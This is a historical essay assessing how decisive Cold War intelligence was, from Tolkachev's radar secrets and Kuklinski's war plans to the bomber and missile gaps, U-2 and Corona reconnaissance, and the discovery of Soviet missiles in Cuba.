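In December 1979 the Defense Department told the CIA that Tolkachev's reports had led the Air Force to completely reverse course on a multimillion-dollar set of electronics for one of its newest fighters. Hoffman mentions a reversal on a $70 million radar, probably the same decision. This is the clearest evidence that Tolkachev's information was decisive, since officials changed a particular programme and at the time gave his reports as the reason. Royden and Hoffman do not explain what the Air Force had planned or what it chose instead, so it is hard to judge how much better the new choice was.

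Military analysts also estimated how much time he had saved them in developing countermeasures. Royden quotes "up to five years" from a seminar in May 1979. The evaluations that Hoffman quotes give at least 18 months, and five years for only one system. The United States would probably have learned most of what he supplied eventually, but later. The CIA had obtained comparable detail about earlier Soviet anti-aircraft missiles only years after the Soviets deployed them. The United States might never have learned other facts, such as the results of Soviet tests of how well fighter radars resisted jamming. The Americans had tried for years to get these results, and their satellites and listening stations could not supply them.

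The head start was more valuable because Moscow did not know about it. When the pilot Viktor Belenko defected to Japan in his MiG-25 in 1976, the Soviets knew at once which aircraft they had lost and began to re-equip it. Tolkachev heard on American radio that the re-equipping would cost $3 billion. He used the figure to argue that several million dollars was a reasonable price for the information he had given the CIA about the new equipment. In 1980 a CIA memorandum estimated that, even if the Soviets discovered his spying, they would need eight to ten years to replace what he had given away.

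### The two-billion-dollar estimate

The CIA asked the Air Force roughly how much money Tolkachev had saved in research and development, and the book's title comes from the answer, "somewhere in the neighborhood of $2 billion". According to Hoffman, the Air Force gave this estimate before anyone there had looked at the 179 rolls of film. *The Billion Dollar Spy* (Dujmovic, 2016), a review by a former CIA historian, dates the estimate to 1980 in one place and to 1982 in another.

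None of these accounts shows how the $2 billion was calculated. The only change with a published price is the $70 million radar, and the total is nearly thirty times that. The rest may consist of other cancelled or redirected projects, or the Air Force may have counted large programmes that would have proceeded much the same without him. It had no strong reason to keep the estimate low, since it wanted more of the material and the CIA was paying for it.

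By the end of 1983, Tolkachev had a little over a million dollars in an American account, besides the roubles he had received in Moscow. If he saved the Air Force only one hundredth of the $2 billion it estimated, that $20 million would still have justified what the CIA paid him.

Hoffman also points to air combat. US Air Force fighters shot down 39 Iraqi aircraft in 1991 without losing one to an Iraqi fighter, and later fighting in the Balkans brought the score to 48 to zero. Hoffman and Dujmovic treat Tolkachev's information as one cause among many. It is hard to say how much it contributed, because American pilots also had better training, radar aircraft to guide them and far more support. An Iraqi MiG-25 probably shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on the first night of the 1991 war, so the Journal goes too far in crediting Tolkachev with helping to ensure that no Soviet-built aircraft has shot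 down an American fighter since the Cold War.

### Doubts about Tolkachev

Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, thinks the KGB controlled Tolkachev from the start. Fischer (2015) cites the memoir of Rem Krasilnikov, the KGB general in charge of dangles, who compared the search for Tolkachev's betrayer to looking for a black cat in a dark room with no cat in it. *Well that was fast…* (2016) quotes an article in which Fischer argues that the CIA recruited double agents "on an industrial scale". Another CIA agent, code-named EASTBOUND, also sold information on military radars, and Soviet and East German sources have since confirmed that he was a double. Fischer has also argued that Tolkachev could not have photographed documents at home during the day because he worked too far away.

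Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief for The Washington Post, told NPR's *From Blueprints To Betrayal* that the walk took 20 minutes. A round trip during a one-hour break would have left Tolkachev about 20 minutes for photography, which is tight but possible. Fischer also thinks the KGB was joking when it claimed that Tolkachev, whose first name was Adolf, first asked the CIA for a copy of *Mein Kampf*. Royden dates that request to April 1983, more than four years after the first meeting, and says Tolkachev asked for a Bible and Golda Meir's memoirs at the same time.

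The National Security Archive (2016) answered Fischer with the transcript of a Politburo meeting on 25 September 1986. The KGB's chief, Viktor Chebrikov, told Mikhail Gorbachev that Tolkachev had given the enemy "very important military-technical secrets" and that his sentence had been carried out the day before. Chebrikov had no foreign audience to fool at the meeting, though the KGB might have hidden a deception even from the Politburo.

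The designs themselves are better evidence that Tolkachev was genuine. In March 1979 a senior military official reported that everything in them that the Americans could check agreed with their photographs and intercepts. A double agent must tell some truth to be believed, but accurate designs for weapons not yet in service would have been an extraordinary sacrifice for the KGB to make to deceive the CIA. False designs would have become harder to pass off as the weapons appeared, yet American specialists kept using his material until about 1990. Fischer is right that so many double agents should make people more suspicious of any Soviet volunteer, but Tolkachev was very probably genuine.

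### Kuklinski's war plans and martial law

Kuklinski offered to spy for the Americans in 1972 and gave the CIA more than 40,000 pages over the next nine years, according to the Wilson Center's *Declassified Documents on the Controversial Warsaw Pact Spy*. He was an aide to General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who became Poland's prime minister in 1981. His papers included plans for how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would fight in Europe and how Moscow would command the Polish army in wartime. Such plans show where commanders intend to send a tank division in a war and who will give the order, which a satellite photograph of its base cannot show.

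From 1980 Kuklinski also reported on his own government's plans to crush Solidarity, the independent trade union. The CIA's *Preparing for Martial Law* lists more than 75 documents, including one on the tasks of national and provincial officials in an emergency. Kramer (2009), in *The Kuklinski Files and the Polish Crisis of 1980-1981*, concluded that the release was only a small part of the CIA's Kuklinski material on martial law, so any judgement of how much Washington knew is provisional.

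In early December 1980 Kuklinski warned that Soviet, Czechoslovak and East German divisions were about to enter Poland under cover of an exercise. Satellites had also shown Soviet preparations. President Carter publicly warned Moscow on 7 December, and no invasion came. Kuklinski's warning probably made Washington's response firmer, but there is little reason to think that it stopped an invasion. The Pact's leaders had met in Moscow two days before Carter's warning and left the Polish leaders to handle the crisis themselves. *New Evidence on the Polish Crisis 1980-1982* reports that Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Pact's commander, later claimed that the Soviets had never intended to intervene and cited his adjutant's notebooks, though he had an obvious interest in that version.

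The CIA smuggled Kuklinski out of Poland in early November 1981. Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December, and his forces interned thousands of people. The American government had not warned Solidarity. The crackdown surprised Washington, according to History News Network's *New Book Publishes Key Documents on 25th Anniversary of Crackdown on Solidarity*. Earlier that year, American officials had concluded that Poland's leaders would use martial law only to "maximize deterrence" against Moscow.

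American officials had the Polish government's plans for martial law but were still surprised when it carried them out. The documents described how the government would do this but not when, because nobody had chosen a date by the time Kuklinski left. By December he could no longer report from inside the General Staff. The officials had also come to see the plans as a way of keeping the Soviets out, so more documents like these might not have changed their minds.

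The need to protect Kuklinski could explain why Washington kept quiet before November, but not afterwards, when he was safe and the Polish government knew he had gone. American officials may still have feared that a warning would provoke an uprising and bloodshed, or a Soviet invasion. Solidarity's leaders might have used even a few weeks' notice to hide people, money and printing presses, so the martial law plans might have been decisive if Washington had used them differently. By the counterfactual test, they were not decisive in December 1981, because the crackdown would have gone much the same way if Washington had never seen them.

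### Vetrov and the technology thieves

For at least 18 months in the early 1980s, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell, passed papers to the French showing what technology the Soviet Union was stealing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* says that the papers gave the West its first detailed look at a campaign on which the Soviets spent $1.4 billion a year, and that about 60 per cent of the stolen technology came from the United States. Knowing what the Soviets wanted to steal also gave the West a good guide to what Soviet industry could not make. The papers also named hundreds of Soviet agents in dozens of countries.

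The names also helped Western countries expel Soviet officials. France expelled 47 in April 1983, and other countries expelled more. Dujmovic calls it a persistent myth that the CIA blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982 by planting faulty versions of technology it knew the Soviets wanted, though Hoffman repeats the story in his book. Dujmovic says that American officials discussed such sabotage until 1986 but never approved it.

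### Conrad and the value of unused war plans

The Warsaw Pact got NATO war plans from Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant who looked after secret documents at the headquarters of a US Army division in West Germany. From the mid-1970s he sold copies to Hungarian intelligence, which shared them with Moscow. The documents showed where NATO's units would go if war came and how they would defend West Germany. West German police arrested Conrad in 1988, and in 1990 a court in Koblenz sentenced him to life in prison for treason. The presiding judge said that if war had broken out, NATO might soon have had to choose between surrender and using nuclear weapons on German soil.

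Royden similarly claims that Tolkachev's information could have meant the difference between victory and defeat in a war with the Soviet Union. Neither claim can be tested, because the war never took place. In the late 1970s each alliance had important parts of the other's war plans, and nobody can say which would have gained more from them. Some of the advantages might have cancelled each other out.

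The value of a stolen war plan is very uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the chance of war while the plan is current is 1 per cent, having the plan raises the chance of victory from 40 to 60 per cent, and defeat would cost a trillion dollars more than victory. The plan is then worth 0.01 × 0.2 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. If the chance of war is one in a thousand, it is worth $200 million. Historians still disagree about how close the Cold War came to open war, and the plan's effect on the chance of victory and the added cost of defeat are no easier to estimate.

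A stolen plan can also change the chance of war. Conrad's documents might have reassured Moscow that NATO was preparing to defend West Germany rather than attack, or they might have encouraged Soviet generals to think they could win. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later said that Kuklinski's papers had let the Americans plan to disrupt the Pact's command posts instead of relying only on a massive strike against its advancing forces. If so, the papers changed American war planning, whether or not the new plan would have worked.

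War plans go out of date faster than weapons. The Soviets would have needed years to replace the radars Tolkachev had compromised, but NATO could begin moving units and rewriting its plans as soon as it knew what Conrad had sold.

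## What aircraft and satellites showed about Soviet weapons, 1949 to 1961

In the first years of the Cold War, the United States had no spy like Tolkachev or Kuklinski reporting on Soviet weapons. For most of the 1950s, no Western service had a military source with access to the Soviet missile programme, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA documents and histories. American officials had to look for physical evidence, such as radioactive dust from a test or a launch pad in a forest clearing. They estimated what they could not observe, and several of their estimates were badly wrong.

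### The first Soviet atomic test

The CIA's first forecast, in October 1946, was that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. According to Burr (2009), the analysts still gave mid-1953 on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

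The analysts based the forecast mainly on how much uranium the Soviets could get. Pre-war geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and General Groves had secured most of the supply elsewhere. The analysts also believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

Yet the analysts had a report that conflicted with their uranium figures. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, revealed that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was to produce uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for perhaps 60 tons of uranium. That June they acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but decided that the Soviets did not have enough ore to run them.

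If the forecasters had trusted the Bitterfeld source, they would probably have predicted an earlier test. But they could hardly have learned the date of the test from information about calcium, and even the earliest date they considered that June was January 1950.

An American weather plane picked up the first sign of a Soviet atomic test on 3 September 1949, when a briefing chart still listed 1953 as the most likely year for one. The plane was flying from Japan to Alaska with filter papers to catch radioactive dust, and one of them gave 85 counts a minute. The threshold for an alert was 50, though it had been 100 until 1 August, according to Doyle Northrup and Donald Rock in a CIA article published by the National Security Archive. A second filter from the same flight gave 153, which would have set off an alert under the old threshold too. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused all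 111 previous alerts.

Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Chemists found that they contained fission products, the fragments of split nuclei. Each kind of fragment decays at a known rate, so the chemists could tell from the proportions when the nuclei had split. They had all split at about the same time in late August, which pointed to a bomb, because the waste in a reactor builds up over months. The debris also showed that the bomb had used plutonium. Weather experts traced the air back to Asia. Scientists later went back to their acoustic records and found two faint signals, from which they worked out the site and size of the explosion.

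In mid-September, while this work was going on, the Pentagon's research board ordered a halt to spending on the detection programme. Its advisers had recommended cutting the budget.

President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Soviet leaders had not known that the Americans could detect a test, and had hoped to keep theirs secret so that Washington would not speed up its weapons work. Without the air samples, they might have kept it secret for some time. No acoustic or seismic station had detected the explosion, the British had no sampling flight scheduled until 14 September, and the next Soviet test was two years away. The samples were therefore probably decisive for the timing of the American response, including Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb.

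### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American air attachés counted 28 of the new Bison long-range bombers flying past at a Moscow air show. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, describes how such sightings helped produce a forecast of 500 bombers within four or five years. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they had flown. They calculated the Moscow factory's floor space from German wartime photographs, then assumed that the plant worked two shifts, that its output would rise as an American factory's would, and that the Soviets would build a second plant. The high figure looked right to them because they also believed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers.

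CIA economists who knew about Soviet factory markings found the mistake in the Air Force's estimate of Bison bomber production. Attachés had photographed Bisons around the factory through long lenses, and the tail numbers all ended in digits from 0 to 4. The economists concluded that the factory made Bisons in batches of five, not ten, and was producing about half as many as the Air Force thought.

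The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, but it did not have to be large. If the batches had held ten aircraft, each Bison in the photographs would have had about an even chance of a last digit above 4. The chance of seeing no such digit would have been about one in a thousand with ten different aircraft, but one in eight with only three.

The argument was still unsettled when the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The agencies then dropped the high bomber figures and decided that Moscow was putting its effort into missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, completed in August 1960, put the Soviet heavy bomber force at 135.

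### The missile gap

The Soviets launched Sputnik a few weeks after their first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies estimated that the Soviets would have up to ten ICBMs at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 500 two or three years later. Kaplan thinks Air Force intelligence had essentially taken the number from its estimate of Soviet bombers and applied it to ICBMs.

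The analysts called 500 an arbitrary figure. The following year, they explained in a footnote to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* that it was a measure of how many the Soviets could produce and deploy, not an estimate of how many they would have. Such figures still fed fears of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, which Democratic senators used against President Eisenhower.

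From 1960 the agencies concentrated on launchers, because a missile without one is no immediate threat. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) forecast 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. The table shows how the agencies' figures for mid-1961 changed. The later figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in Bird and Bird's collection, and the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The figure of 10 to 25 in the last row is for September 1961.

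| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

Parkinson and Potter give the true number of launchers in mid-1961 as 4, the same as a year earlier.

Analysts could not have worked out that number by reasoning better about Soviet industry, which could have supported ten launchers or several hundred. The Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model. The first model was enormous, needed a lot of ground equipment and ran on a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Western analysts did not know about this decision and took the continued test flights as a sign that the Soviets would deploy the missile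 widely.

They also tried to work out how many missiles the Soviets would want, but their estimates depended on what they thought Moscow was aiming for. In February 1960 most of the agencies thought it wanted a force for deterrence and pre-emptive attack, and predicted 350 to 450 launchers by mid-1963, when the Soviets actually had 91. The head of Air Force intelligence thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority", and predicted 640.

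Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was also bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a few months later CIA analysts accepted this as fact. They had some reason to believe him, because the Soviet announcement of an ICBM test in 1957 had been true, and the agencies had observed at the time that such statements usually were.

### From the U-2 to Corona

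The U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, began crossing the Soviet Union in 1956. In August 1957 one flew directly over the missile test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two days after the Soviets announced a successful ICBM test. But U-2 pilots made only 24 flights over the country, and Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months, partly because Moscow protested and partly because he hoped for an arms agreement.

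U-2 pilots took good pictures of the two main missile test ranges but covered few of the places where the Soviets might have based missiles. Analysts expected to find ICBMs near railways, since only trains could move them, but the aircraft had not photographed all the lines. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers while he was on his way to photograph suspected bases at Plesetsk and Yurya, in the north. Parkinson and Potter think he would have identified launch facilities at both. Eisenhower sent no more U-2s over the Soviet Union after that.

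The Air Force thought the missiles were there but nobody had photographed them yet. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, said in briefings that ICBMs were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. By April 1960 an interagency group had reviewed the evidence on about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only Tyuratam.

In August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt, the Americans recovered film from Corona, their first reconnaissance satellite. The mission yielded more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, but its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's and provided no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies still could not tell whether they had found so few sites because the Soviets had built few or because the satellites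 had missed them.

By September they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Interpreters had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. They could recognise the bases because the layouts closely resembled those of the launch sites at the test range.

A rough calculation shows why half the territory was enough. The analysts assumed eight launchers per complex in their forecasts, so a force of 200 launchers would have needed 25 complexes. If each complex had an even chance of being in the photographed half, the chance of finding five or fewer was about 1 in 500. If the cameras had covered only a tenth of the likely territory, the chance of missing all 25 would have been about 7 in 100, so finding none on a few U-2 flights was much weaker evidence.

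This assumes that the Soviets had not put their bases outside the photographed areas, and that interpreters would have recognised a base when they saw one. The same search gave some support to the second assumption, because interpreters identified about 50 fixed sites for medium-range missiles between the Baltic and southern Ukraine, even though analysts had expected those missiles to be in mobile units.

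The new estimate also agreed with what Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported that spring. The estimate was still too high for 1961, but the agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 was correct.

### Low estimates without satellite pictures

The Army and Navy had cut their figure for mid-1961 to 50 by 1 August 1960, more than two weeks before the first Corona film came back. In the February estimate both had chosen about 140, although Kaplan says that they were already as low as 50 by then. They probably changed their minds because of the search of suspected sites between February and August. In August the head of Army intelligence argued that there was no evidence of more ICBMs than the Soviets needed for testing. He thought other agencies were overestimating because they dismissed "negative indications" as insufficient.

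He was right, and others could have drawn the same conclusion from the test flights. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to have made between 30 and 40 flights in total by the following July. By late August 1959 they had made only 25, and the panel decided there was no crash programme.

Even 50 launchers was more than twelve times the true number, and officials had reasons to distrust the low figures. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and the Air Force's case for thousands of missiles depended on a large Soviet force. This gave the Army and Navy a reason to estimate low, and the Air Force just as strong a reason to estimate high. Navy intelligence also had a poor record, since its chief had kept doubting for years that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Readers of the August 1960 estimate, which had 36 dissenting footnotes, had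 little way of telling which service was right until the satellite pictures arrived.

Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap even without satellite photographs. He had asked an aide what became of the bomber gap, and the answer made him more confident in resisting the alarm about missiles. But he kept the U-2 secret from his critics in Congress, and the United States had already started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957.

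Corona came too late to prevent that reaction. Bird and Bird credit the September 1961 estimate with providing a sounder basis for buying weapons in 1962 and 1963, and with exposing Khrushchev's bluff as a crisis over Berlin was nearing its peak. Four days after the agencies issued the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, published its main finding in The Washington Post. He wrote that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs, not nearly enough to consider a surprise attack.

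## The U-2 photographs, Penkovsky's documents and the missiles in Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Soviet leaders began planning to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, whose communist government under Fidel Castro the United States had tried to overthrow the year before. They sent no messages about the plan, even in code, so American codebreakers had none to read. Heitchue (2022) explains that the few senior officials involved carried everything by hand. They called the operation Anadyr, after a town in the far north-east of Siberia, so that other Soviet officials would expect an Arctic exercise. But from September Soviet drivers had to haul the missiles through Cuba on trailers 65 to 70 feet long, where anyone beside the road could see them.

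### Refugees, agents and false alarms

Washington had been receiving reports of missiles in Cuba for years. After the crisis, Richard Lehman of the CIA reviewed the agency's files. His findings, printed in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, include 211 reports of missile activity from before 1962, all of which were false or described something other than missiles. Some informants had reported Soviet weapons, including intercontinental missiles, before Moscow had sent Cuba any arms.

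In February 1962 the CIA set up a centre at Opa-locka, near Miami, where trained interrogators questioned refugees in Spanish. Analysts asked photo interpreters to check what people on the ground had reported. Between the end of May and early October the interpreters examined 138 reports. Only three described missile activity that could not be explained by anti-aircraft or coastal defence missiles, and the photographs contradicted all three. From mid-August analysts had orders not to publish anything about missile bases until the interpreters had checked it.

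The order was reasonable because so many reports had been wrong, but it worked only where an aircraft had recently taken pictures. On 29 August a U-2 photographed eight sites in western Cuba for the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that had shot down Powers in 1960. Refugees could now truthfully report missiles that did not threaten the United States. Several had pointed to farms near Sagua la Grande, for example, and the aircraft found an SA-2 site there.

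### The September estimate and McCone's dissent

On 19 September the intelligence agencies issued an estimate on the Soviet build-up in Cuba, which Sherman Kent's office had prepared. They concluded that Moscow was mainly trying to protect Castro from an American attack. They judged that Moscow could gain a considerable military advantage by basing medium-range missiles on the island, but that this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean taking far greater risks than before. They thought a submarine base more likely.

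John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed. He was a Californian engineer and businessman, and a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* lists his warnings. On 10 August he speculated that the unidentified cargoes reaching Cuba might include medium-range missiles. On 23 August he asked President Kennedy and his advisers why the Soviets needed so many anti-aircraft missiles unless they wanted to hide something.

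McCone then left to get married and argued by cable from his honeymoon in France. On 10 September he wrote that the defences were too expensive to make sense as ordinary security, especially when Cuba still let refugees leave and travellers enter and leave freely. They also seemed to exceed what Moscow had given most of its satellites. He thought the Soviets might be protecting the island from overflights before bringing in medium-range missiles. When he received the estimate's conclusions, he replied that a missile base would give Moscow a strong bargaining position in other disputes, so its leaders might take an unexpected risk to get one.

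McCone's colleagues had some reason to discount this. Holland (2005) points out in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that the Soviets had already sent SA-2s to other friendly countries without sending nuclear missiles after them. McCone had also suggested in August that the United States fake a provocation at its Guantánamo base as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Officials who knew about the proposal could easily suspect that he wanted to find missiles.

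### The gap in the photographs

Until September the CIA had normally flown a U-2 over Cuba twice a month, from west to east and back. The flight of 5 September concentrated on the centre and east. Around then one U-2 strayed over Soviet territory near Sakhalin, and Taiwan lost another over China. At a White House meeting on 10 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, argued that losing an aircraft over Cuba would cause an international uproar and endanger the legal flights off the coast. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, supported him. Bundy had asked the planners that morning whether anyone involved in the missions might want to provoke an incident.

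The officials replaced one long CIA flight with four short ones, two to stay over international waters and two to cross only small parts of Cuba. Then the weather turned bad. The CIA did not usually send a U-2 if forecasters expected cloud over more than a quarter of the important targets. Between 5 and 26 September it flew only one mission, which brought back no usable pictures.

A CIA memorandum of February 1963 blamed the delay solely on the weather. This can't be the full explanation, because none of the four routes covered the area around San Cristóbal, west of Havana, where the first missiles went. The flight that the CIA itself had proposed on 10 September would also have missed this area, since it was to cover Cuba east of Havana. Ending the old routine of flights across the whole island did more harm. Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal on 17 or 18 September, so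 such a flight could have found it late that month if the skies had been clear.

The estimate probably made the gap longer. On 20 September Marshall Carter, who was running the CIA in McCone's absence, asked for the restrictions to be reconsidered, and Rusk refused. Carter's case was weak because the agencies had formally agreed the day before that Soviet missiles were unlikely.

### How the CIA chose San Cristóbal

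Better reports from the ground were already on their way. On 12 September a Cuban in Havana saw a Soviet convoy with 20 long trailers. When questioned, the witness sketched the shape of the load and picked out the SS-4, a medium-range missile, from a set of photographs. The CIA distributed this account on 21 September, two days after the estimate. Another witness had seen a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September, and that report arrived on the 27th. Analysts tentatively concluded that both had seen the same convoy.

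A CIA agent in Cuba had meanwhile described, in secret writing, an area near San Cristóbal bounded by four towns. Guards were keeping people away from a farm there, and the agent believed that the secret work inside involved missiles. Holland dates this information to 7 September, at least ten days before the missile equipment arrived, so the agent had seen the preparations and the guards but not the weapons. The report was weak evidence until the convoy sightings gave analysts reason to think that missiles were heading to the same area. Between 1 and 3 October they wrote a target card to request photographs of it.

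By then, CIA officers were so worried about their standing with the White House that they asked a colonel from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, to make the request. On 4 October McCone, who had returned, told the committee overseeing covert operations that nobody had photographed the western end of Cuba for a month, so the CIA could not say whether the Soviets were building an offensive base.

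The committee met again on 9 October. A CIA officer put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six, and Kennedy approved a single flight across the west. Its official purpose was to see whether the SA-2 sites would fire, but the planners also drew the route over the suspect area.

Major Richard Heyser flew a U-2 over Cuba on 14 October and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Nobody fired at him. According to NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a history from the US agency that now analyses such imagery, eight cans of film reached the interpreters just before ten the next morning. Shortly before four that afternoon, one interpreter announced that there were medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba.

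### Who found the missiles

Keeley (2022), a CIA historian, argues in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* that human sources discovered the missiles and the U-2 only confirmed them. Keeley makes the fair point that the first ballistic missiles landed on 8 or 9 September, so earlier reports of them had to be wrong. People noticed the missiles within days of their arrival. Keeley also credits CIA agents with the two convoy sightings, though Lehman traces them to the interrogation centre at Opa-locka. If Lehman is right, the best descriptions of the missiles came from people questioned after leaving Cuba rather than from agents.

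Lehman found no ground reports of the medium-range missile sites that the Soviets were also building near Sagua la Grande. If Heyser's route on 14 October had missed San Cristóbal, another U-2 would probably have photographed missiles within days. Officials approved two more flights to cover all of Cuba on 15 October, before they had been told what was on Heyser's film.

By the counterfactual test, the reports from the ground may have been decisive only for those few days. They mattered more if, as Keeley suspects, officials would otherwise have kept the U-2s away from western Cuba. But McCone was pressing for flights there anyway, and Holland finds that nobody at the 9 October meeting argued for them on the basis of the suspected missile site alone.

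Even a short delay in finding the missiles could have mattered. The historian Raymond Garthoff, whom Holland quotes, thinks that finding them a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Holland considers what would have happened if the Americans had found them a week or ten days later. Kennedy would then have learned of the missiles and, at the same time, that some were ready to fire. He would have had less time to settle on a response short of an attack, and might have had to accept worse terms. Garthoff and Holland could both be right, since an extra week matters more when a president has little time to decide.

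### Whether reasoning could have been enough

Kent (1964) defended the estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, an article in the CIA's internal journal. He admitted that the estimate was wrong but denied that his staff had ignored evidence. CIA investigators later picked out eight items that could be related to offensive weapons, from more than a thousand that human observers had supplied in the six months before the flight. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, but that none of those had arrived by 19 September. His dates are largely correct. The CIA had sent out the agent's report about the four towns on 18 September, but the report mentioned missiles only as a belief.

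Kent's staff had no direct evidence, so they had relied on how the Soviets usually behaved. Moscow had been careful in earlier crises, and they assumed it knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. They concluded that Soviet leaders would see the risk and avoid it. Kent wrote that they had missed the decision to put missiles in Cuba because they could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake. He felt partly vindicated because the Americans reacted as his office had expected and Khrushchev had to back down.

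That defence works better for a mystery than for a secret. Khrushchev had made his decision months before, and his missiles were in Cuba by 19 September. If an action would be foolish, that is a reason to expect that an opponent won't take it, but it is not evidence about whether he already has. Kent's staff also kept reasoning this way for too long. On 8 October a panel from his office advised that American overflights would not provoke Moscow into providing medium-range missile bases, although Moscow had already begun to do so. By then the CIA's target card for San Cristóbal was at least five days old. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) revisits Kent's article and concludes that being aware of mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

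McCone reached the right answer from much the same information, but partly for the wrong reason. According to the Soviet planner Anatoli Gribkov and his American co-author, whom Holland cites, the SA-2s were there to protect the missiles from air attack. Khrushchev thought camouflage would hide the missiles from cameras. McCone's theory also gave him the wrong timetable. He expected the Soviets to finish the air defences before bringing in the missiles, but the first missiles had landed a day or two before he sent his cable on 10 September. Taken literally, his theory implied that they were still some weeks away.

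A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the SA-2s could have raised an official's estimate that ballistic missiles were coming. Suppose the official began with an estimate of 10 per cent. Moscow would almost certainly have sent SA-2s with the missiles, but it might also have sent them half the time without missiles, as it had sent such defences to other allies. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability to only about 18 per cent. If defences on this scale were unusual for an ally and the ratio was 4, the probability rises to about 31 per cent. Nobody in August could have justified a much higher ratio from the SA-2s alone.

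A 31 per cent chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba is a very good reason to risk an aircraft but a poor reason to stop Soviet ships at sea, and Kennedy could hardly have asked allies to support him on that basis. When he did act, he sent envoys with intelligence briefers to allied leaders. McCone's reasoning showed that someone needed to look, and his insistence in October helped to get the U-2 over western Cuba. But his reasoning could not establish where the missiles were, what type they were or how soon crews could fire them.

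### Penkovsky's missile manuals

The photographs did not answer all of these questions either. On 16 October CIA analysts wrote a first assessment, which is in CIA's *Crisis*. They could tell from the size of the trailers that the missiles were either SS-3s, with a range of 700 nautical miles, or SS-4s, with a range of 1,100. An SS-4 could reach Washington and 18 bomber and tanker bases, while an SS-3 could reach only seven of the bases. The analysts thought some missiles might be ready within a few weeks if fuel, communications and warheads were available.

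To narrow this down, analysts could use documents from Oleg Penkovsky, the colonel in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) who had reported on Soviet missile strength in 1961. *Dead Drop* (Duns, 2014) describes how Penkovsky approached two American students in Moscow in August 1960 and begged them to take an envelope to the American embassy. The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, ran him jointly from spring 1961. He photographed secret documents for them, including missile manuals. The KGB arrested him on 22 October 1962, the day Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, and the Soviets shot him in 1963.

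A missile manual is useful to a photo interpreter because soldiers tend to set up their equipment as they have been taught. The manual shows which vehicles belong to a launch unit, how far apart they stand and what the crew must do before firing. An interpreter who sees a missile trailer next to an erector, the machine that raises the missile upright, can compare the layout with the manual and identify the type. If the next day's pictures show new cables or fuel trucks, the manual also shows which steps remain and roughly how long they take.

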